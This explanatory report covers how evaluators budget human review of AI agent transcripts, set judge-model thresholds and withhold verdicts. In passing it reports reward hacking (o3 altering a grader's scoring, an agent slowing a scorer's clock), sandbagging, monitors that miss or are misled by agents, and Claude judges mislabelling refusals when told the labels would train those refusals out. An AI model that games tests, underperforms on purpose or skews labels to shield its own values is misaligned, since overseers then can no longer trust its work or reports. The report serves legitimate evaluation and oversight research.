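where *n* is the number of transcripts that go to people, *m* is the minutes each reader spends on one, *r* is the number of readers per transcript, *d* is the share on which they disagree and *t* is the person-minutes needed to settle a disagreement. If two people read 300 transcripts at 20 minutes each, disagree about 10% of them and spend a quarter of an hour together on every disagreement, the total is 300 × (40 + 3) minutes, or 215 hours.

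### How long people take to read a transcript

There seem to be no published timings for deciding whether a long agent run was safe. The closest figures come from studies in which people found the mistakes in failed runs. The most useful are from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for which three hired experts went through 289 logs step by step. Each expert took about 14 minutes per run when runs averaged 8 steps and 31 minutes when they averaged 33, and the whole job took 346 hours.

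A straight line through those two averages gives about 9 minutes to get started and 40 seconds for each step. The sixteen-step date example would then take about 20 minutes, the figure used in the calculations below, and a run of 300 steps would take about three and a half hours. These estimates are uncertain because the line rests on only two points. A safety reviewer might also be quicker, since these experts had to explain each mistake and describe what the agent should have done.

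Other projects report similar reading times but very different totals. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent a total of 84 hours on 184 logs, or 27.5 person-minutes per log, and were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators needed 30 minutes for a research task and 40 for a software task. Four rounds of checking then added 20 minutes each, bringing the totals to 110 and 120 minutes. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) prices both projects at $20 an hour and gets about $9 and $38 per transcript, though security specialists would charge far more.

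Harder material takes even longer to review. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), each auditor had 90 minutes of active work for one AI-run research project, excluding time spent waiting for experiments or writing up findings. They also had two AI-written audits to start from. The paper assumes that in practice people would audit only a very small number of projects this closely.

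Some teams cut reading time by having a model read the transcripts first. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens, and each would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary speed. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore proposed passages where the agent might have gone wrong, and one person checked each proposal against the transcript. This saves a lot of time, but a reader who starts from the proposed passages can easily miss an error elsewhere.

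*Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps. Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each complete run, so the draft probably saved the reviewers more writing than reading. The two reviewers' kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94 on the main labels. They may have agreed partly because they both started from the same draft.

### When failures are rare

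Suppose a team has 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which are bad, and a judge that catches 98% of the bad ones with a 5% false-alarm rate. The judge flags 98 bad transcripts and 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Reading all 5,093 at 20 minutes each takes about 1,700 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work for one person and about 17 hours for each bad transcript found. Having a second person read every flagged transcript would double the reading time, and resolving disagreements would add more.

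Nearly all of the cost comes from false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | Transcripts to read | Bad ones among them | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,093 | 98 | 1,698 |
| 1% | 1,097 | 98 | 366 |
| 0.1% | 198 | 98 | 66 |

The judge's sensitivity hardly affects the workload. If the judge caught only 78 of the bad runs, the team would read 20 fewer transcripts and save less than seven hours. So when failures are this rare, a tool builder who wants to save reviewers' time should focus on reducing false alarms.

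The time per transcript matters just as much. If the judge cites the steps that triggered each flag and a reviewer can check those in three minutes, reviewing the 5,093 flags takes 255 hours. The reviewer then relies on the judge to have cited the right steps.

A false-alarm rate that suits one team can leave another with more transcripts than it can read. METR (2025) estimated that it could handle a rate of about 5% in its own evaluations, given their usual size and the researchers' time. On 2,000 runs, that would mean 100 false alarms, or 33 hours of reading. It makes more sense to calculate the acceptable rate from the hours available for review. A team with 400 hours can read 1,200 transcripts, so for 100,000 runs it needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%.

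A post on the forum LessWrong, *a proposal for a highly effective ai safety org*, suggests hiring 1,000 people for $5 million a month to read transcripts flagged by a monitor that misses little but raises many false alarms. If each person worked 160 hours a month and spent 20 minutes on each transcript, the team could read 480,000 transcripts a month. That would easily cover the judge's flags in the example, but the team would need 19 months to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan picked out.

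### What a random sample can show

A team can also ignore the judge and read transcripts at random. If it finds no failures in *n* transcripts, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below about 1% therefore takes 300 transcripts with no failures, or 100 hours of reading.

Ruling out rarer failures takes far more reading. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000, the team has to read about 3,000 transcripts, which takes 1,000 hours. This assumes readers always recognise the behaviour. If they catch only 80% of cases, they need to read about 3,750 transcripts.

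Reading runs at random is a poor way to find rare failures. In the pile of 100,000, a random sample of 5,093 runs would take as much work to read as all of the judge's flags but would contain about five bad runs instead of 98. A random sample doesn't depend on the judge, though, so it is as likely to include a type of failure the judge always misses as any other equally common type.

### AI auditors tested on METR's transcripts

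The 98% and 5% in the example are close to what good judge models have achieved on METR's dataset MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the runs and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained behaviour that could spoil an evaluation.

Only 103 of these are natural examples of reward hacking. METR also wanted to test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), but it found no clear natural cases. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or refuse tasks in various ways, then had another model remove references to those instructions from the reasoning. This produced about 1,500 runs, though METR warns that many of them are more obvious than real sandbagging would be.

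METR assumed that the remaining 8,229 runs were harmless, with an estimated label error of 6%. That is about 490 wrong labels, more than the 411 false alarms that a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise on the same runs, so the labels are too inaccurate to measure such a judge. METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed runs, where the best ones caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate.

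Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with five models as auditors: GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

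In one run that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming-contest problems. It noticed that its code shared a package with the grader, and it changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an article on the news site OpenTools, gives more exact figures. GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, and the detection rate for sandbagging was 71% to 81%. GPT-5 had also been METR's best monitor, so newer models can't explain the whole improvement over METR's 87%. METR has published only about two-thirds of its transcripts, so the two tests may have used different runs. With so few natural examples, a handful of cases can also change the result by several percentage points.

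OpenTools gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches at scale. This ratio depends on the base rate. An auditor with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce it if about 3.3% of runs were bad. If one run in 1,000 is bad, the same auditor raises about 51 false alarms for each real catch. MALT can't show which base rate is closer to ordinary use, because METR went looking for bad runs and says that their frequency in the dataset is not a meaningful base rate.

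Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The reasoning behind this is sound for common behaviours. If a judge flags a share *q* of all runs, and its sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* are known, the base rate is

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Errors in individual verdicts then matter less, because the formula subtracts the false alarms as a group. But the formula needs an accurate value of *f*. A false-alarm rate of 5% measured on 1,014 harmless runs could be anywhere from about 3.8% to 6.5%. If 14% of runs are bad, the estimate could fall between about 12.5% and 15%, which is good enough for most purposes. If 0.1% are bad, it could fall anywhere from zero to 1.4%, so the judge's flags alone aren't enough to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

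A team that only needs the approximate number of real failures can avoid most of the reading by checking a random sample of the flags. In the example with 5,093 flags, it would expect to find about ten real failures in a sample of 500, and could then estimate that all the flags together contain between about 50 and 190. Reading the sample takes 167 hours instead of 1,700. The estimate leaves out failures that the judge missed.

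### Ranking transcripts for review

A judge can also score transcripts by how urgently someone should read them. Reviewers then start with the most urgent and stop when their time runs out, so nobody has to set a threshold for "unsafe" in advance.

Anthropic uses such a score to look for users who misuse Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then outputs whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. The output also includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The method takes little compute because Claude has already processed the conversation, whereas a separate judge would have to process it again.

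At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures treat a stronger classifier's output as the truth, so they measure agreement between two automated systems, not the share of real misuse caught. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of truly harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78% of those. Self-assessment then catches at least 62% of truly harmful conversations, and up to 82% if it also catches everything the classifier missed. It evidently catches some of what the classifier missed, since Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified, but only human labels could narrow the range.

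Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！*, reports that Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. Grouping removes many random errors. If an account has 100 harmless conversations and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of five or more false alarms is about 0.3%. Grouping doesn't remove errors with a common cause, so a security company that discusses malware all day may be sent to the safety team every night.

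Evaluators can group flags by task. If 40 runs of one task are all flagged for the same shortcut, the task probably has a flaw, and reading three or four of the runs may be enough to confirm it.

The self-grading part of Anthropic's method is less suited to agent evaluations than to finding misuse. A search for misuse mainly examines the user's behavior, but in an agent evaluation the model would be grading its own. Mythos 5, for example, had already convinced itself that its targets were simulated. A separate judge should set the priorities in agent evaluations.

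Ranking also requires scores that differ. METR asked its monitors for a score from 0 to 10 and found that they seldom used the values in between. If a judge gives 800 transcripts a 10 and a team can read only 300, the score doesn't help the team choose which ones to read. Describing what the middle scores mean may help. The judge in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, gave each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest work scores near 0, a first suspicious step, such as probing the checking program, scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores 0.85 or above.

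### Why some unflagged transcripts need reading

Ranking runs by monitor score can put real failures at the bottom of the list. In METR's data, an agent asked to make a program run faster replaced the scorer's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so the program appeared to finish almost at once. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A team working down from the highest scores would have reached this run last, if at all. METR found several other obvious cases by other means after its monitors had failed to flag them.

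The table compares three ways to use 1,400 readings, or about 470 hours of review, on the same 100,000 transcripts. It assumes a ranking that would catch 78 of the 100 bad runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Plan | Bad runs read | What the team learns about the runs it didn't read |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 at random | 1 or 2 | Their failure rate is probably below 0.5% |
| The 1,400 with the highest scores | At least 78 | Nothing |
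| The 1,100 with the highest scores and 300 of the rest at random | At least 78 | If the 300 are clean, the failure rate is probably below 1% |

The mixed plan is the best of the three for most teams. It gives up any failures ranked between positions 1,101 and 1,400, of which there are at most 22, but it lets teams check the judge.

That check is fairly weak. A failure rate just under 1% in the other 98,900 transcripts would still mean almost 1,000 bad runs. If there were only ten, the team would have to read about a quarter of those transcripts to be 95% sure of finding at least one, which would take some 8,500 hours. A random sample of 300 can, however, reveal a common problem that the judge doesn't detect. If such a problem affects 2% of the runs, the sample has a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them.

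Reviewers can make better use of their reading time by using other signals to choose what to read. METR found much of the reward hacking it identified by looking for unusually high scores and searching for words such as "hack" and "exploit". Some of the sample should still be chosen at random, because these methods only catch what somebody thought to look for.

Anthropic combined automated screening with human review after it discovered that contractors had been using its models with the biological-weapons filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude Sonnet 5 checked everything the contractors had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found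 no clearly concerning misuse.

Reading every unexplained transcript and only sampling the explained ones was sensible, but a sample of 30 can easily miss a few harmful transcripts. If eight of the 378 explained transcripts had been harmful, the sample would have had only about an even chance of including any of them. Sonnet 5 had flagged every transcript in both groups, so reading them couldn't show what it had missed.

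A small team can review transcripts regularly. The software blog tianpan.co, in *Why The Weekly Transcript Review Beats Your AI Dashboard* (2026), recommends a weekly meeting to read a mixed sample together. The sample includes three transcripts that the safety classifier flagged, five that scored well but seemed wrong to someone skimming them, four from the most common type of request, and three chosen at random to catch unusual cases that the other categories miss. Three random transcripts a week is 156 a year, so a year with no failures among them would put the failure rate below about 2%.

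A team that uses a mixed sample has to weight the results before it reports a rate. Suppose the team finds 78 bad runs among the 1,100 with the highest scores and one among the 300 random ones. The raw share is 79 out of 1,400, or 5.6%, but that is high mostly because the team chose to read suspicious runs. Each random run represents about 330 runs outside the top 1,100, so the best estimate is 78 + 330 = 408 bad runs, or 0.4% of the total. Because this estimate relies on a single case in 300, the number of bad runs outside the top 1,100 could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 1,800. The team should find out why the judge missed that run and search the unflagged runs for others like it.

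## Deciding which verdicts to withhold

A team with limited reading time has to choose which cases go to people, based on how likely the tool is to be wrong about each case and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. The system should decline when declining would do less harm than the expected harm from its best answer.

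*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers the simplest case, in which there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally bad. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining to answer, the system should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be correct.

### The rule for a single run

In a safety evaluation, missed failures and false alarms are seldom equally bad. Suppose a missed failure causes about 17 hours of work for staff, a false alarm wastes 50 minutes of their time and a review takes 20 minutes.

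If a run contains a failure with probability *p*, passing the run has an expected loss of 100*p*, and failing it has an expected loss of 5(1 − *p*). A review has a loss of 2 whatever the value of *p*, assuming for now that reviewers are always right.

| Probability of failure | Cost of "pass" | Cost of "fail" | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | Pass |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 2 | Review |
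| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 2 | Review |
| 80% | 80 | 1 | 2 | Fail |

The tool should pass runs with a failure probability *p* below 2%, because passing has the lowest expected loss when 100*p* is less than 2. It should fail runs with a probability above 60%, because failing has the lowest expected loss when 5(1 − *p*) is less than 2. It should send the rest to a person. The tool only needs to estimate *p* accurately enough to tell which of these three ranges a run falls in.

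Without the option of review, the tool would switch from "pass" to "fail" at about 4.8%, where both verdicts have an expected cost of about 4.8. A review is therefore worth at most about 4.8, so if each review costs 5, the tool should never request one.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and this narrows the band. If they miss a share *m* of failures and wrongly fail a share *a* of harmless runs, a review costs

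2 + 100*mp* + 5*a*(1 − *p*).

If reviewers miss 20% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of harmless runs, the band shrinks from 2–60% to about 2.8–11%. The band disappears if they miss more than about 53% of failures.

The upper threshold falls so far because wrongly clearing a run causes a loss of 100, while failing a harmless run causes a loss of only 5. At a 30% chance of failure, failing the run has a lower expected loss than sending it to a reviewer who might wrongly clear it. A team that finds this absurd has probably set the loss for a false alarm too low.

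### Why a judge's stated confidence is a poor guide

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The obvious substitute is the judge model's stated confidence.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this on a problem with known answers. A judge running on GPT-5.6 read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, predicted how 100 rolls of each would turn out and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to nearly complete. The error in the table ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one.

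| Information about the die | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 91 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 | 59 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 15 |

The judge gave its highest confidence ratings when it had no information, and low ratings to its best predictions. Sending the lowest-rated cases to people worked no better than sending random ones. The judge may partly have been rating how sensible its guess was, since equal odds are the sensible guess for an unknown die. Even so, it would be a mistake for a tool to treat a rating of 91 as a 91% chance of being right.

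The same judge did badly at predicting how 100 human annotators had split on each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Its average error was three times what sampling noise alone would produce, but its stated confidence averaged above 90.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found similar overconfidence when model judges chose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 22 percentage points. It gave a correct choice higher confidence than a wrong one only 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. The probability the model assigned to its chosen label was just as inflated, but it was higher for a correct choice than a wrong one 64% of the time.

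### Turning signals into probabilities

Running the judge several times or adding a second judge gives a better signal, but neither gives a probability directly. A judge can make the same mistake every time. If two judges disagree, at least one is wrong, which is a good reason to send the run to a person, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

An evaluator can use human labels to convert any of these signals into a probability of failure. The evaluator groups the labelled cases by score and counts how many in each group were labelled as failures. The example below uses invented numbers for a judge that rates suspicion from 0 to 10.

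| Judge's score | Labelled runs | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 3–7 | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| 8–10 | 80 | 60 | 75% |

With the original thresholds of 2% and 60%, the tool would pass the first group, send the second to people and fail the third. But three failures in 300 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 2.6%, so the first group's rate could be above the 2% threshold. A cautious team would label more low-scoring runs before passing them automatically.

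The shares also depend on how common failures are. About 16% of the labelled runs were failures. If the tool were used on a set where only 1% were failures, and the judge behaved as before, the share of failures in the top group would fall from 75% to about 14%. The runs in that group should then go to review.

Separate thresholds for "pass" and "fail" also make the rule less sensitive to errors in the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed a different threshold for each class.

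How to handle an uncertain case depends on why it is uncertain. Lail separates a judge's ignorance, which more labels can reduce, from real disagreement among people, which they can't. On the sentence pairs, choosing cases by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error per label than choosing them by total uncertainty. Labelling the cases with the fewest existing labels did about as well, so it isn't yet clear that estimating ignorance is worth the extra work. The distinction still helps in deciding when to ask another reader, who can help when the judge lacks knowledge but would only add one more opinion when people are evenly split.

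### How "Trust or Escalate" works

Jung and colleagues use calibration to provide a statistical guarantee that a judge's verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The method then looks for a confidence threshold above which the judge's verdicts meet the target.

1. People label a calibration set. The main experiments used 500 pairs of answers.
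2. The judge labels the same pairs and gets a confidence score for each. To produce the score, the researchers prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's choices, and average the resulting probabilities. They call this Simulated Annotators. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.
3. Starting from the highest confidence, the software lowers the threshold step by step. At each step, it counts how often the accepted verdicts differ from the human labels and calculates an upper bound on the true rate.
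4. It stops before the bound exceeds the permitted disagreement, here 15%.
5. In use, the judge's verdict stands if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise, the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and if no judge is confident enough, the method gives no verdict.

The upper bound in the third step reduces the risk of accepting a threshold because of a lucky sample. Ten disagreements in 200 accepted verdicts is a rate of 5%, and the 90% upper bound is just under 8%. One disagreement in 20 is also 5%, but the upper bound is 18%. A target of 85% agreement allows at most 15% disagreement, so it would rule out that threshold.

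The researchers tested the method on real chatbot conversations, splitting the data at random 1,000 times. The table shows how often each approach reached 85% agreement.

| Approach | Pairs given a verdict | Splits that reached 85% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepted when its confidence is at least 85% | 95% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted to the labels with no upper bound | 61% | 54% |
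| Full method with three judges | 63% | 91% |

Fitting a threshold without a safety margin failed almost half the time, although it gave about as many verdicts as the full method. The full method used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its verdicts and cheaper models for the rest. People agreed with each other less on the pairs it left undecided (82%) than on those it judged (90%), so the undecided pairs were harder for people too.

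### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the cases the tool will judge. It treats the human majority as correct, and it covers the average over accepted verdicts, so accuracy can be much lower on a particular kind of case. Jung and colleagues tested the method under changed conditions by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of splits. This is encouraging, but all the answers came from the same chatbot site, and no one was attacking the models.

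A bigger problem for safety work is that when failures are rare, a judge that confidently passes every run could still meet the target for overall agreement. A safety tool should therefore calibrate its passes separately, by measuring how many of the runs it would pass are really failures.

Later work changes the confidence signal or extends the guarantee to other tasks. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the judge favours whichever answer comes first, the average is near 50% and the method abstains. With a 10% error limit, a confidence threshold qualifies only if the calibration verdicts it accepts include at least ten correct ones, plus nine more for every error. If no threshold qualifies, the method abstains on everything. Its actual error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, and it accepted up to 2.4 times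 as many verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. The guarantee is weaker than in *Trust or Escalate* because it holds on average over possible calibration sets, not with high probability for the one a team has.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers comparisons among more than two answers. Its method produces a shortlist that very probably includes the answer people prefer, and picks a winner only when it can certify the choice.

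Other studies show how these guarantees can fail. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to models' own answers. A threshold calibrated on easy questions gave a 23% error rate on hard ones, well above the target. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites other work in which such guarantees failed on new data unless they were verified again.

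Long agent transcripts remain largely untested. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies a commercial judge that passes uncertain cases to another model, reports that every judge it tried was near chance on long free text without a reference answer. It did not test agent runs. A team that wants this kind of guarantee for agent evaluations will have to collect its own labels.

### When judges share a blind spot

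A common shortcut is to accept a verdict when several judges agree. This works well if their errors are independent, but models with similar training often make the same mistakes.

Suppose no judge can recognise 30% of failures, and each judge independently misses 20% of the rest. A single judge then misses 44% of all failures. With three judges, 30.6% of failures are still missed by all three, and adding more judges can't bring that figure below 30%.

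An evaluator who knew only that a single judge misses 44% of failures, and assumed the judges' errors were independent, would expect all three judges to miss 8.5% of failures. If 10% of runs are failures and the judges raise no false alarms, they would put the chance of failure after three passes at 0.9% and clear the run. The true chance is 3.3%, which is high enough to send the run to a person.

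Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, measured how well unanimous juries of models judge code. They asked 15 open models to write database queries for 82 plain-language requests about an online shop. The six best models then judged all 492 of their queries, including their own. Ullah and Serwadda tested every possible jury, from a single model to all six, and a jury accepted a query only if every member called it correct.

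The researchers labeled each query by running it and a human-written reference on ten databases with different contents. They counted the query as correct only if the results matched on all ten, so a query that looked right to every judge could still fail.

Some single judges accepted nearly all correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. If three judges erred independently at that rate, all three would accept a wrong query only about 22% of the time, but the best pairs and trios actually accepted just under 60% of wrong queries. Juries of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries, but they also rejected more correct ones, probably because a larger jury is more likely to include a strict judge.

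Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous juries of strong models over single judges. This is hard to accept for anything important, because in their own results the juries let through more than half of the bad code. The rates are rough, because most of the judges were good at the task and wrote few wrong queries to test the juries on. A jury's performance also varied with the model that wrote the code, so an average over several models can mislead a team that uses only one.

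In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four red-team judges had a similar weakness and failed on the same outputs. A team that relies on agreement among judges should have people label a sample of the unanimous passes, or check them by running the code where possible. Otherwise, it cannot detect the failures that all its judges miss.

### When to withhold a whole class of verdicts

A confidence threshold helps only if the confidence score is informative for the case being judged. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the right answer is hard to determine from the available information, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything the system has learned from. It describes a filter that can catch novel cases before the system makes a prediction. A safety tool needs similar checks, and five conditions justify withholding verdicts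 however confident the judge is.

The first is that nobody has labelled cases from this setting, meaning this judge and rubric on this kind of task, model and attack. The test is to have people read a random sample of the runs that the judge would pass. With the costs above, fewer than 2% may be failures. The 3/*n* rule gives about 150 runs if none of them is a failure, and the team needs about 240 if one is. In general, the number of clean passes needed is

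3 × (cost of a missed failure) / (cost of a review).

A smaller sample can still reveal that a judge is unfit. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes an audit that can prove that a judge's calibration fails in a new domain, but not that it works there. The labels must also use the same categories as the verdict the tool will issue. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of whether models admit they can't answer, the judge agreed well with people when the researchers merged "I don't know" with "the question rests on a false premise". The paper notes that this agreement doesn't validate the distinction between the two, on which its main score depends. Similarly, a judge that reliably detects that something went wrong in a run may still be poor at telling cheating from an honest mistake.

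The tool should also withhold verdicts when people can't agree on the criterion. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The team should measure how well two people agree on new cases after it has revised the criterion's wording. A suggested cut-off is half. If both people mark fewer than half of the runs that at least one of them marks as failures, the tool should show the votes and withhold the verdict. If they disagree on just one kind of case, such as replies that change the subject, the tool can withhold verdicts only for those cases.

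An incomplete record is easier to detect. Software can check that the instructions are present, that every tool call has a result and that the run didn't stop in the middle of a message. A person then has to decide whether the missing part matters. A log without the model's reasoning can show that the agent edited a test file, but not whether it intended to deceive anyone. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of whether models give in to users, excluded truncated replies. Agreement between its annotators was 0.63 (kappa) on complete replies and 0.14 on truncated ones, so their labels for the truncated replies couldn't have been used to check a judge.

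The fourth condition is that something other than the evidence could sway the judge. The most familiar example is the agent's own account of what it did, as when Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Evaluators can test for this by running the judge on a sample of runs with and without the agent's reasoning and closing message. If removing them often changes the verdict, the tool should withhold verdicts on that type of run until a person has compared the agent's account with the tool results.

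A judge's label can also depend on what the label will be used for. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help run a surveillance system. The judges only had to label whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. It hadn't, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told the judges that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train the refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74% of the time. When they instead told the judges that "compliant" transcripts would be used this way, the rates fell to 17% and 3%.

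Judges from other companies were wrong 1% to 14% of the time under the first prompt. This doesn't mean they are safer in general, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Removing the sentence about training helped, but Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 28% of the time. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" worked better, cutting the model's error rate under the first prompt from 86% to 7%, although the model then often refused to give a label. An evaluator can repeat this test by changing the stated purpose, keeping the transcript fixed, and checking that the labels stay the same.

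Finally, the tool should withhold verdicts when an error would be too grave and too hard to reverse. If a wrong "pass" would give an agent control of a live system where a failure means a loss of 10,000 units, the tool may pass only runs with a failure probability below 0.02%. Establishing that rate would take about 15,000 clean passes, or 5,000 hours of reading at 20 minutes each. A team will almost never have that many labels. Without them, a person should make the decision, with the judge's findings as one source of evidence. A wrong "fail" can be grave too. If publicly accusing a developer's model of breaking into a system would mean a loss of 100 units when untrue, the tool should be more than 98% sure before it issues that verdict.

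### The case for issuing verdicts

Withholding verdicts would be a mistake for many evaluations, most clearly those where code can check the outcome directly, such as whether a booking exists in an airline's database. A reviewer reading the transcript would be slower and less reliable. In the date example, a program can compare the test file before and after the run and report with near certainty that it changed. A judge or a person may still be needed to decide whether the change was cheating, but not to establish that it happened.

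Judge models can be trusted just as much on narrow questions. Liu and colleagues tested a judge whose prompt described each type of scenario and what counted as abstaining in it, and its verdicts almost always matched the human majority. Having people review every response would have been expensive and would have changed few of the verdicts.

Comparisons between versions of a model can be useful even when the judge is fairly inaccurate. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of harmless runs. If the true failure rate falls from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 24% to 17%. Both measured rates are too high, but they correctly show an improvement, and with these error rates the measured drop is always 70% of the real one. A team that changes its agent every day needs quick comparisons like this because it can't wait for people to read hundreds of transcripts each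 time.

The comparison fails if the judge's errors differ between the versions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that this can happen even with identical prompts, because a new version may write in a style that the judge scores differently. It recommends checking, on a labelled sample from each version, whether the judge's calibrated scores match the human scores on average. If they don't, the team should recalibrate or stop making claims about that version's absolute score.

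Imperfect verdicts can also be used to estimate how common a behaviour is, because a formula can correct the overall rate for the judge's errors without correcting each verdict. The correction still works when the base rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that the statistical benefit depends on the task as well as the judge, so a correction that works well on one benchmark may add little on another.

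The strongest argument for automated verdicts is volume. When a team has millions of transcripts, people will never read most of them. Withholding a verdict makes sense only if it leads to some follow-up, because a run left in a queue nobody reads has in effect passed. Its expected loss is then 100*p*, not the 2 used in the rule for a review. At a 50% chance of failure, an unread run has an expected loss of 50, compared with 2.5 for an automated "fail".

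### Keeping "cannot tell" from becoming a dumping ground

One objection to allowing "cannot tell" as a verdict is that a judge can use it to avoid hard cases, and a developer can use it to keep embarrassing runs out of the failure count. A badly chosen threshold can also withhold verdicts needlessly, without anyone intending it. In the study of easy and hard questions, a threshold calibrated on hard questions blocked answers to all the easy ones. A threshold calibrated on easy questions would have allowed answers to all of them, with an error rate of 0.8%.

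The experiments by Lynch and colleagues directly support the objection. They added a third label, "decline to label", to the task about refusals. Under the original definition, the Claude judges mostly chose it, and none gave the correct answer, although it was clear from the transcripts. Some still gave the wrong label, from 4% of the time for Mythos Preview to 27% for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 never declined and was right 87% of the time. The option prevented many wrong labels, but lack of information wasn't the reason the judges chose it.

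Ignoring missing answers can also make a problem look smaller than it is. In an earlier run of the same experiment, many of Opus 4.8's answers hit the token limit before reaching a label, and the measured rate of wrong labels was 50%. With a higher limit, nearly all the answers were complete, and the rate rose to 74%.

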